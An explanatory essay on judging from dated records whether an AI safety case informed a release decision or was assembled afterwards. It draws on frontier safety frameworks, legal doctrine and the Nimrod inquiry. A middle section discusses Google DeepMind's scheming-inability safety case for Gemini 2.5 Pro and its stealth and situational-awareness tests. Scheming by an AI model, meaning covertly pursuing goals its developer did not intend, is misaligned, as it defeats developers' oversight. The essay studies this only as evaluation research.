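# Telling whether an AI safety argument informed a release decision or was assembled afterwards, from the order of the records

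## Safety arguments, release decisions and the records behind them

A company that releases a powerful AI model usually publishes an argument that the model is safe enough to release. Sometimes people with the power to delay the launch read this argument beforehand and take it into account, and sometimes staff assemble it after the company has decided to launch, to justify that decision. The finished documents can look much the same, but their histories differ and leave dated records such as test logs, drafts, comments and approvals. A reviewer who can see even some of these records can ask what happened in what order. Very little writing addresses this question for AI specifically, and most of the tested methods come from law, auditing, medicine and engineering.

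### Safety cases, system cards and risk reports

The safety case is the most demanding of the documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. A safety case has four parts. The objectives define "safe enough"; in one illustrative sketch, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Readers are supposed to presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. Test results or a checklist of good practices therefore don't qualify on their own, because the author has to explain why the results give enough assurance.

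In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes a safety case before a major decision, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then it goes to whoever decides, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases this way for years, though critics complain that they can become mere paperwork. A case written after the decision may still be a sound argument about the system, but it can't have informed that decision.

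A system card, also called a model card, is the safety report that readers expect when a new model launches; Fortune (2025) uses the two names interchangeably. It describes how the developer built and tested the model and what limitations the tests found. Developers revise cards after publication and don't always date them precisely. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for instance, is dated "November, 2025" and carries a notice that Google may update its cards from time to time. Readers can't tell from that date whether the card came before or after a launch in the same month.

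Periodic risk reports follow the calendar rather than model releases. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced them on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to a report every three to six months. Each report is to cover all its publicly deployed models, plus any internally deployed models that it judges could pose significant further risk. Outsiders can write such reports too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than individual models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of public releases.

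A periodic report may cover models that have been in use for months, so its date doesn't show when the reasoning took place. An August report on a model released in May might contain new analysis, or it might repeat an assessment that staff finished in April. A passage that refers to a particular approval would be more useful than the date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review process before internal deployment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), lists reviews of past decisions among the planned contents of these reports. Such passages can lead a reviewer to an older record, although they are themselves accounts written later.

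### From evaluation to release

Several developers have published a safety framework, a company-wide policy for assessing and controlling severe risks, whereas a safety case concerns one system. The path to release is fairly easy to follow in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026.

Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind tests it against "critical capability levels", at which a model without countermeasures could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone mount a cyberattack. Alert thresholds warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the model reaches no level of concern, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable and does not require a safety case. If it reaches a critical level, engineers build safeguards, and staff write a residual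 risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains with the safeguards in place, and a supplementary safety case. For a lower tier of "tracked" levels, staff write the assessment without the safety case. An "appropriate governance function" must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before the model can be deployed externally. Monitoring continues after launch, and material changes to the safety case go back for review.

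A release often involves several decisions. Under the same framework, Google DeepMind may give a model to a small number of trusted testers without the full capability assessment, provided the governance function accepts the risk. Later versions of a model need a fresh assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier justification. A document can therefore come after one approval and before the next. Testing after launch is also ordinary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment among the elements that recur in developers' policies. A test result dated a month after launch isn't suspicious in itself, but it is if someone offers it as a reason for the launch.

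Each step can leave its own trace:

- Evaluations leave logs, which ideally identify the exact version of the model and the time of each run.
- Writing leaves drafts, and internal review leaves comments and the authors' replies to them.
- Approval leaves minutes or a sign-off, sometimes with conditions attached.
- Release leaves an announcement and public documents, which the developer may later revise.

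The approval record is usually the most useful record for questions of timing. It gives the date of the decision and, if the minute-taker was careful, lists the papers that the decision-makers had in front of them. A published card or safety case can at best give an indirect account of either.

### Who can see the records

A company's own reviewers can in principle consult everything, while outside evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them. For its 2026 pilot, METR got access to the participants' most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about capabilities, internal use and monitoring. METR considers this more direct access than earlier arrangements gave, but the material covered the models and their use and did not include a file on any release decision. Companies could also redact non-public information, or leave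 the pilot silently before they approved any of it for publication. METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Regulators' access to records depends on the law and on what a company volunteers. In its framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Its examples are model characteristics, evaluation results and mitigation plans, and don't include drafts or minutes. The public gets only the finished documents and the press coverage, so most people who ask whether a safety argument informed a release are working from the records least useful for finding out.

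### The Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case

A review published in April 2026 shows how much a reader can learn from the finished documents. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a "scheming inability" safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The argument is roughly that a model would need both the stealth of a top human operator and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

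*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They had limited contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They also read the model card and the company's framework, but they still could not tell whether the safety case had played a part in the deployment decision or was only exploratory research. Members of the review team listed fourteen purposes Google DeepMind might have had in publishing it, including supporting a deployment decision, setting an industry standard for evaluations, pre-empting criticism and heading off regulation.

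The dates explain some of the difficulty. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced the model in *Gemini 2.5* on March 25, 2025, and an experimental version was available that day in Google AI Studio and, to subscribers, in the Gemini app. The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, just over three weeks later. It contains no results from tests for dangerous capabilities and promises a report on them "soon". The safety case came out between May 1 and May 9, since Barrett and colleagues date it to May and the May 9 edition of the model card cites it as published.

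The card's late publication led 60 UK lawmakers to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both sides could be right about the facts, since the company may have finished testing in good time even though the card came out three weeks late. The signatories also asked for exact testing timelines, which would have helped to show whether the testing was late too.

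Publication dates don't show whether the safety case informed the release decision either, because the argument may have existed well before May. The model cards offer somewhat better evidence. In both editions Google wrote that its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed data from "assurance evaluations" and made the release decisions. Those evaluations cover content policies and risks specific to formats such as images and audio. Neither edition lists the safety case among the material the council considered. In the May edition Google added that tests on the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. That would have been a reason for release that didn't depend on a safety case about scheming.

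The test scores support the same conclusion. Google reported in May that the March model had solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges. It said it had updated these results using new versions of the tests, which were published with the safety case. So the council probably did not have these figures in March, though it may have had older ones.

The wording of Google's model cards offers a smaller clue. The April card listed the dangerous-capability tests from Google's framework among evaluations "held prior to release" to inform decisions. The May card omitted "prior to release" from that passage and moved the framework tests to a separate section. This is weak evidence, since the May card covers two versions of the model and the changes could be ordinary editing.

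Company policy did not require such a document either. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, dated February 4, 2025, describes the rules in force at the March launch. A model that reached a critical level for misuse needed a safety case, and the company could make the model generally available only if a governance body approved that case. For deceptive alignment, which included scheming, the company described an initial approach based on detecting the relevant abilities and exploring automated monitoring. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level of either kind. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the later edition that the reviewers consulted, still called the misalignment levels exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

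For the March launch, then, the public documents lean towards research rather than decision support. They don't exclude the possibility that someone on the council read a draft. But March 25 is only one of the decisions that the safety case might have supported:

| Decision | Date | When the safety case came out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use at Google | Not public, presumably before March 25, 2025 | Afterwards, by more than a month |
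| First public access | March 25, 2025 | 37 to 45 days afterwards |
| Updated preview, labelled 05-06 | About May 6, 2025 | Within days, before or after |
| General availability | Still to come on May 9, 2025 | Beforehand |

The same paper came after one decision and before another. The row for internal use matters because Barrett and colleagues report that Google DeepMind describes the safety case as applying to "internal deployment", without making clear whether that means the laboratory or the whole of Google. General availability matters too, because the February 2025 rules required approval at that point for models that needed a safety case. Nolan reported that the lawmakers instead asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible, so saying that the safety case came "after the release" means taking a side in that disagreement.

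Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers seek an explicit description of a safety case's purpose and of the decisions it is meant to support. To help check the order of events, that description has to identify the version of the document, the approval, who gave it and on what day. The version matters because the reviewers' reference list cites a fourth version of the Phuong paper, and a decision-maker in the spring of 2025 could only have read an earlier version or a draft.

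## What it means for an argument to inform a decision

An argument informed a release decision if a different finding would have changed whether, when or how the company released the model, for example with which safeguards or to which customers. The public records on Gemini 2.5 Pro don't show what Google DeepMind would have done if the scheming tests had gone badly.

### The counterfactual test

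An argument informs a decision if the decision would have been different had the argument reached the opposite conclusion. This test is counterfactual, so an argument can pass it without changing anyone's mind. If executives plan a June launch, read a favourable safety case in May and launch in June as planned, the case still informed the decision, provided that a bad result would have made them delay.

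The "different finding" has to be one that the tests could plausibly have produced. Nearly any company would cancel a launch over a horrifying enough result, and hardly any would over a trivial one, so neither extreme reveals much. Between these extremes, a finding can change the decision to different degrees. One score might lead engineers to add a filter, a worse one might restrict the model to vetted customers, and only a very bad one might stop the release. Nobody can observe what would have happened after a different finding, so a reviewer has to infer it, usually from several weak signs.

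Whether an argument informed a decision depends on its reasoning rather than on the document that sets it out. Even a poor argument can inform a decision. If executives would have halted a launch had the model failed a badly designed test, that test informed their decision.

Some decisions that shape a model's safety are made long before its release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise existing work on safety cases for advanced AI because it mostly justifies finished systems at the point of deployment. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because planes don't crash in tests. A safety case written after an AI model is finished can still change the launch date or the safeguards, but not the choice of training data. Buhl and colleagues note that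 in some fields the developer writes a safety case before building the system and keeps updating it, so the case can also influence the design.

### Four histories of one test

Suppose a company plans to release a model on June 10. Its staff test whether the model can help an amateur break into a computer network, and the model succeeds on 6% of the tasks. At least four sequences of events could have led to the published safety argument that cites this score.

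In the first case, the test ends on June 2. The executive in charge of the release has already told staff in writing that a score above 20% would postpone the launch. She reads the result on June 4 and approves the release, so the argument informed her decision.

The second history has the same test, threshold and approval, but nobody writes up the argument until August, after the release. This is late documentation of reasons that predate the release.

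In the third, staff finish the test on June 2 and report it honestly, and the executive reads the report before she signs. But she has privately decided to launch whatever the score, because a competitor is about to release a similar model, and she would have overridden a failing result.

In the fourth case, the company launches on June 10 without considering network attacks. A journalist asks about them in July. Staff then run the test, get 6%, and publish an argument that presents the score as a reason for the release. That argument is post hoc, even if every number in it is correct and the staff believe it.

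| History | Did the executive have the reasons in time? | Would a bad score have changed the release? | Date of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument informed the decision | Yes | Yes | Before the decision |
| Late documentation | Yes | Yes | After the decision |
| Overridden check | Yes | No | Before the decision |
| Post hoc argument | No | No | After the decision, though sometimes before the launch |

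A reviewer who relied only on document dates would accept the overridden check and reject the late documentation, both wrongly. The overridden check is harder to catch because all its paperwork is in order. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers call safety cases that have become mere paperwork "paper safety".

No one knows how often AI developers override checks. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicts that a company very likely wouldn't stop if its staff couldn't make a good safety case. This is an informed opinion about incentives, and the essay offers no release records to support it.

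### The American rule against post hoc reasons

Since the 1940s, American courts reviewing government agencies' decisions have had to distinguish late documentation of the reasons for a decision from arguments devised after it. Their rule doesn't bind private AI developers, but someone reviewing a release can use the same distinction.

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved a plan that made the managers surrender those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while the other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company. The SEC said it was applying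 principles of fairness that courts had already established.

The Court found that the established principles contained no such ban. By then the SEC was offering an argument that may have been better, based on its long experience of reorganisations and on managers' power over their timing. The Court measured the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", so it wouldn't uphold the order on an argument the SEC hadn't relied on when it acted.

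Justice Hugo Black objected that the Court was merely making the SEC use more words. The SEC re-examined the problem, recast its reasoning and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court let stand in 1947. The unchanged result gives Black's objection some support, but the SEC could also have reached it by thinking again and finding that it had been right.

The line between a fuller explanation and a new reason is clearest in the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that let certain unauthorised immigrants who had arrived as children apply for two years' protection from deportation. Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the programme in September 2017 because the Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful. A trial court found her explanation inadequate and gave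 the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. In June 2018 her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left Duke's decision in place and offered three reasons for it:

- The programme was unlawful.
- Even if it wasn't, its legality was doubtful enough that the department should avoid it.
- Several considerations of policy also favoured ending it, including a preference for case-by-case decisions.

The Court held that an agency whose explanation fails can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision. A new decision may rest on new reasons, but the agency must follow the procedures for making one. Nielsen had chosen to explain the old decision, so only her first reason could count. The third appeared nowhere in Duke's memorandum. The second was closer to what the memorandum said, but the Court still treated it as new, because an agency presumably has to act on illegality but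 may choose not to act on a legal doubt.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the rule exists to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court and shouldn't prevent the responsible official from explaining policy. He predicted that the department could relabel Nielsen's memorandum and reissue it. The Supreme Court majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". If an agency can add reasons months later, the public can't respond to them in time, critics have to answer reasons that keep changing, and nobody can be confident that the reasons are more than a "convenient litigating position".

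The same distinction applies to the invented release. Suppose the executive's approval note of June 4 reads "little help to amateurs in network attacks". If the company explains in August how staff chose the tasks and why they set the limit at 20%, it is giving a fuller account of the original reason. If it adds that its monitoring would have caught any attackers anyway, it is giving a new reason, even if the claim is true. The company could still use the point about monitoring to decide in August to keep the model available, but it couldn't honestly offer it as the reason for the June launch.

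The legal rule won't reveal that a check was overridden, though. Courts compare the reasons an official gave at the time with those offered later, so an official who promptly gives a false reason and sticks to it passes. To detect the false reason, they need a separate inquiry into pretext, as in the census citizenship case that Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, compares with the DACA decision.

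### Whether origin matters if the argument is sound

A critic could object that it does not matter when or why an argument was written. An argument with true premises and valid steps is sound regardless, and writing the memorandum late does not make the model more dangerous.

American law is partly consistent with this view. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds that Congress didn't state, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. The Supreme Court explained in 1943 that sending a case back on appeal would be wasteful when the higher court can supply the correct legal ground itself. But a higher court can't supply a finding of fact that only a jury may make, or a policy judgement that belongs to an agency.

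Someone who can rerun the tests and inspect the model has little need to know when the company wrote its safety argument. Most readers have only the results the company reported, and an argument made entirely of true statements can mislead them if the company left out the tests that went badly or never ran the ones most likely to. These readers depend on how the company selected its evidence, and the argument's origin is one of the few clues they have about that.

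*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how the selection of evidence can go wrong without anyone lying. It treats constructing a safety case as a form of motivated reasoning, in which people may be trying to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. For example, developers who expect a model to be harmless may test its hacking ability on tasks that are less likely to bring that ability out. The paper recommends that colleagues who didn't help build the safety case, and then outsiders, search it for gaps, much as a court relies on a prosecutor to argue against the defence. It cites an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

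This answer concedes that a one-sided argument can be useful if a capable opponent has seen the same evidence and attacked it. It also means that writing the argument before the decision isn't enough, because staff can reason towards a desired conclusion then too. The pressure to do so is probably stronger afterwards, when an unfavourable result would embarrass the people who approved the launch.

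An invented calculation shows how much evidential value a reader can lose. Suppose that a reader thinks, before seeing any safety case, that a model has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe model yields a favourable case 95% of the time. Let *u* be the chance that an unsafe model also yields one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is safe, given a favourable case, is

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × *u*).

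With an honest process that catches most unsafe models, *u* might be 30%. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe, and a favourable case is made for 760 of the safe ones and 60 of the unsafe ones. A reader who sees a favourable case should then be about 93% confident that the model is safe (760 out of 820).

Now suppose the authors have to justify a release that has already happened, and they manage to produce a favourable case for 90% of unsafe models. There are now 180 unsafe models with favourable cases, so a favourable case raises the reader's confidence only to about 81% (760 out of 940). The document might be word for word the same, but the reader's confidence rises by one percentage point instead of thirteen.

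A reader who doesn't know which process produced the case, and gives each an even chance, ends up at about 86%. Dated records can help this reader judge which process is more likely. They matter much less to someone who has the complete test logs and the expertise to judge them.

Even if the executive would have overridden a failed check, the testers' favourable report deserves the full 93%, provided they worked honestly and didn't know a failure would be ignored. The reader can then trust the argument but still has no reason to trust the company, which would have launched the model on a bad score too. In practice, the testers may not stay honest. Redwood Research's essay argues that writing a safety case already puts researchers in the mindset of arguing for safety, and that this gets worse when the company wouldn't stop anyway. The essay therefore favours risk reports that present the strongest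 evidence on both sides, with independent reviewers who also examine what the company has redacted.

The same essay considers a serious counterargument. Companies can avoid looking for evidence that would make them look bad, so a report on the available evidence may end with "no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to proceed. Requiring a safety case at least leaves the burden of proof on the developer. The essay accepts that developers should carry this burden but predicts that emphasizing safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.

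### Mixed motives and scattered decisions

Companies release models partly to make money, but that motive doesn't by itself mean that a safety argument had no influence on the decision. The argument informed the decision if a bad finding could have outweighed the commercial motive. Suppose five people vote on a release, and the majority decides. Three would approve it for the revenue whatever the tests show, and two approve it because the safety case persuaded them. A bad finding would have changed the vote from 5–0 to 3–2, and the model would still have been released, so the safety case informed two voters but not the decision. If three voters had relied on the safety case and only two had voted for the revenue, a bad finding would have blocked the release, and the safety case would have informed the decision as well.

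The counterfactual test can also fail when a company has two safety reasons and either would have been enough. Suppose the model scores poorly on hacking tests and a separate filter blocks requests for help with hacking. If either finding alone would have led the company to release the model, then reversing just one wouldn't change the decision, and the test would wrongly indicate that neither mattered. The reviewer has to ask what the company would have done if both findings had been bad. Something like this may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google also drew confidence from its tests of the previous model.

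People sometimes volunteer an answer to the counterfactual question. Nielsen did so in 2018, and Kavanaugh relied on her statement as making clear that the department would end DACA even if the programme were lawful. Taken at face value, it means that a different legal finding wouldn't have changed *her* decision, but it is poor evidence of what Duke would have done nine months earlier. A company's later assurance that it "would have released the model anyway", or that it "would certainly have stopped", has the same weakness and is easy to give.

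The DACA case is also useful for decisions that involve several people. The Attorney General had authority over the legal question, and his answer bound Duke, but she still had to choose how to respond. The Supreme Court read the underlying legal objection as concerning work permits and other benefits, so she could have considered withdrawing those and keeping the protection from deportation. She ended both without explaining why, and that omission was enough for the Court to overturn her decision. In an AI company, a testing team may likewise settle whether a model can help attackers while someone else decides who gets access. For each finding, a reviewer can ask who had authority over the question it left open and how that person handled it.

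Sometimes there is no meeting at which anyone could have refused. A company might, for example, give a model to its own staff in March, to ten partner firms in April and to the public in June, with each team treating the previous step as approval. The results of a hacking test arrive in May, too late to affect the start of staff or partner access. They may lead engineers to add a filter before the public launch, in which case the test informed the filter. Whether it informed the launch itself depends on whether anyone had the authority to call the launch off and would have used it. If there was no such person, even an earlier result could not have stopped the release.

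## Research on organizations that produce evidence after deciding

Companies sometimes gather evidence for decisions they have already made. Management researchers call this "decision-based evidence making", a play on "evidence-based decision making". Their work, along with some older psychology, helps explain why staff would write an argument that nobody needed in order to decide. Each explanation also suggests something to look for in dated records. The researchers weren't studying AI releases, so these suggestions are inferences from how people behave in other settings.

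### Making, informing and supporting a decision

In *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2010), Peter Tingling and Michael Brydon write that evidence can make a decision, inform it or support it. In the earlier invented example of the network attack test, the score makes the decision if a company rule postpones any launch after a score above 20%. If an executive weighs the score against other considerations, it informs the decision. If she approves the launch and then asks staff for figures to show the board, the figures support the decision. The counterfactual test would count the first two uses as influence, but not the third.

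Tingling and Brydon rely on their own research and consulting. One of their cases is a large North American financial institution considering a new e-mail system. It had already reviewed the available systems twice, and both reviews had recommended staying with the existing supplier. But the head of a small, profitable and influential division wanted to switch, because the new system would work better with a specialised tool that only his division used. Someone reading the file later should ask what had changed since the second review. A new product or price would justify looking again. If the only change was a powerful manager's stated preference, a third review that favoured switching would deserve less weight than the first two.

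Cases like this show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Tingling and Brydon claim that evidence enters decisions less often than the business press suggests, but they base this on an impression from experience, not a count.

They don't condemn the practice outright, and whether they consider it bad depends on the role the evidence plays. One reader, Charles H. Green, commented that they were still too hard on it. In his experience with professional-service firms, people use evidence to support decisions far more often than to make them, and this often works well because good leaders can apply principles quickly. He has a point, since an experienced engineer may be right to reject a design before she can say why, and a later calculation can help her explain the choice to the colleagues who have to carry it out. The calculation becomes misleading if those colleagues think a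 different result would have changed her mind. Evidence that an AI company gathers after a launch can likewise help explain the decision, but it becomes misleading if people think a different result would have changed it.

People can also shape evidence to fit a decision before anyone formally makes it. Tingling and Brydon warn that subordinates do this to match what they think their leaders expect. Another reader, Walter P. Blass, recalled that in 1983 the American telephone company AT&T considered buying a Dutch telecommunications business from Philips. His strategic-planning group warned of serious risks, including a fall in the Dutch guilder. A "messenger" then told him that the vice-chairman was known to favour the deal and that he would lose any chance of promotion if he didn't go along. Blass refused, and AT&T went ahead anyway.

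This is one man's recollection, in a comment under an article. But if he had given in, the file would contain a favourable study dated before the purchase, and a reviewer who checked only the dates would conclude that the study had informed the decision. To detect the pressure, the reviewer would need an earlier draft or a note of the visit.

### Why people produce evidence that nobody needs

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organizations keep asking for more information while ignoring what they have, and that people collect and interpret much of the information that justifies a decision only after they have more or less made it. Their paper is theoretical and draws on other researchers' studies of organizations. Part of their explanation is that managers are blamed more for deciding with too little information than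 for gathering too much, and someone else often pays for the gathering. They also argue that where people admire rational choice, having a lot of information makes a manager look competent, even if the manager hasn't read it.

If a company commissioned a safety argument for appearances, its records should contain many documents but little evidence that anyone read them. The approval minutes might cite the report without mentioning its findings, or the document system might have no record of an approver opening the file. Both have innocent explanations. Feldman and March point out that organizations also collect information in case it turns out to matter. An executive may also have listened to a briefing instead of reading the report, so an unopened file is weak evidence unless the calendars also show no briefing.

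Ann Langley studied how three organizations used formal analysis for *In Search of Rationality* (1989). She found that people wanted analysis for information, for communication, for direction and control, and for symbolic reasons. The purpose depended partly on the relative rank of the people who requested, carried out and received the analysis. A reviewer can look for these relationships in the commissioning request and the circulation list. A researcher who sends a safety report up to an undecided executive is probably trying to influence the executive's decision. An executive who has already approved the launch and orders a report addressed to journalists probably has a different purpose. However, a report's purpose doesn't establish whether it influenced the decision, because a report written purely to persuade a board may change the board's mind.

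In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play a financial officer giving $10 million of research money to one of two company divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $10 million. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a failing choice put more into it to prove that they had been right.

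The equivalent in a release file would be a burst of favourable analysis soon after bad news, commissioned by the people who signed the approval. It would be more telling if a newcomer who had no part in the approval responded to the same news by restricting the model. However, Staw measured spending by students rather than evidence-gathering by managers, and a struggling division may need more money. The people who approved a model are also often the ones who know it best, so it would be natural to ask them to investigate a problem with it.

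J. Edward Russo and his colleagues found a bias that begins before people have decided. In *The Distortion of Information During Decisions* (1996) and later experiments, people chose between two options, such as two restaurants, while reading about one feature at a time. After each feature, they rated how strongly it favoured either option and said which option was ahead. A second group rated the same features without forming a preference. The people who were choosing rated new information as more favourable to whichever option was already ahead than the second group did. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), Russo, Carlson and Meloy used this bias to lead people to choose an option they would otherwise have considered worse, largely by presenting a point in its favour first.

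This kind of distortion can occur before any decision is made, so the dates of the records won't reveal it. A team that already leans towards launching in April may read a worrying test result in May as a quirk and a reassuring one as solid, then sign an approval in June that it sincerely believes. A reviewer can look for this with the experimenters' method, by asking outsiders who know nothing of the launch plans to rate each test result from 1 (strongly for delay) to 9 (strongly for release). If the outsiders give an average of 4 to results that the team's notes from the time treat as a 6, the team read them as two points more favourable to release than the outsiders did. The team may know more about the tests, so the gap is a reason to ask for its reasoning rather than proof of bias.

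### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started because fuel had overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which was completed about a year and a half before the fire.

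The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

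| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1969, 1979 and 1989 | Manufacturers introduce three design flaws that later contribute to the fire |
| April 2001 | Work on the safety case begins |
| September 2002 | New regulations require safety cases for military aircraft |
| 2004 | BAE Systems presents its phases as complete at handover meetings |
| November 2004 | A hot-air duct ruptures on another Nimrod, XV227 |
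| March 2005 | The authors finish the safety case |
| September 2, 2006 | XV230 catches fire and explodes |

Someone who had only the dates would find little wrong with the Nimrod safety case. Work on it began 17 months before the regulations appeared and finished in time to inform every later decision to keep the aircraft flying. It came more than thirty years after the first Nimrod entered service, but any aircraft older than the regulations would have had its safety case late.

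The contents revealed much more. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately hid the scale of this unfinished work from its customer at the handover meetings. QinetiQ then signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. The project team later classified H73 as "tolerable" on grounds that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate.

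He wrote this with hindsight, and nobody could have known before the fire which hazard would prove fatal. But a reader with the hazard list could have seen in 2004 that the analysis was too incomplete to show that the aircraft was safe. That reader would have learned nothing from the sign-off alone. The unread reports also match what Feldman and March would predict if people wanted a safety case mainly to have one.

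Haddon-Cave's explanation is that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A good record is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about rare disasters. If, hypothetically, the risk of a fatal fire were about 3 in 10,000 per flight, there would still be about a 5% chance of 10,000 flights without one. Earlier flights were also a poor guide to the danger from the permanent refuelling equipment that British Aerospace added around 1989.

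In the invented release, the executive would have overridden the check by ignoring a bad score, but in the Nimrod case the assumption of safety seems to have kept anyone from reaching a bad finding at all. Haddon-Cave believes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks, that people would have dealt with them, and that XV230 would have survived. He may be too confident that people would have acted, since the duct rupture on XV227, which he says should have been a "wake up call", didn't prevent the accident. Budgets were also a powerful distraction. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes a former senior officer who told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

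Motives are also hard to infer from such a file, because concealment and complacency can both produce a confident conclusion while hazards remain open. Haddon-Cave accused BAE Systems of deliberate non-disclosure, but he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and blamed its structure, culture and procedures instead. BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*).

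In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave said that none of the personnel or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to draw up its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. The safety case can hardly have informed the everyday choices of people who had never heard of it, so a reviewer should check who received a safety argument as well as when.

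He also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. A witness at an earlier British inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had described auditors who tended to "chase paper trails" instead of finding out what was happening on the ground. Anyone who examines the order of records could make the same mistake, because an analysis may be worthless even if its dates are correct and its approvals complete.

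Haddon-Cave endorsed the advice of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, on safety cases for old aircraft. They thought it counterproductive to "reverse engineer" the safety case that someone should have written during development. Whoever writes a late safety case should identify the hazards, say where the controls fall short, and help managers decide which risks to accept and where to spend money.

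### The dispute over AI safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on risk reports, thinks that writing a safety case harms researchers' judgement. His worry is similar to the finding by Russo's team that people distort new information to favour the leading option. In a release decision, the leading option would be to launch, and the new information would be test results. He also expects that a focus on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. The risk report he prefers would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks that the evidence is too weak to rule out, and it wouldn't have to conclude how high the risk is.

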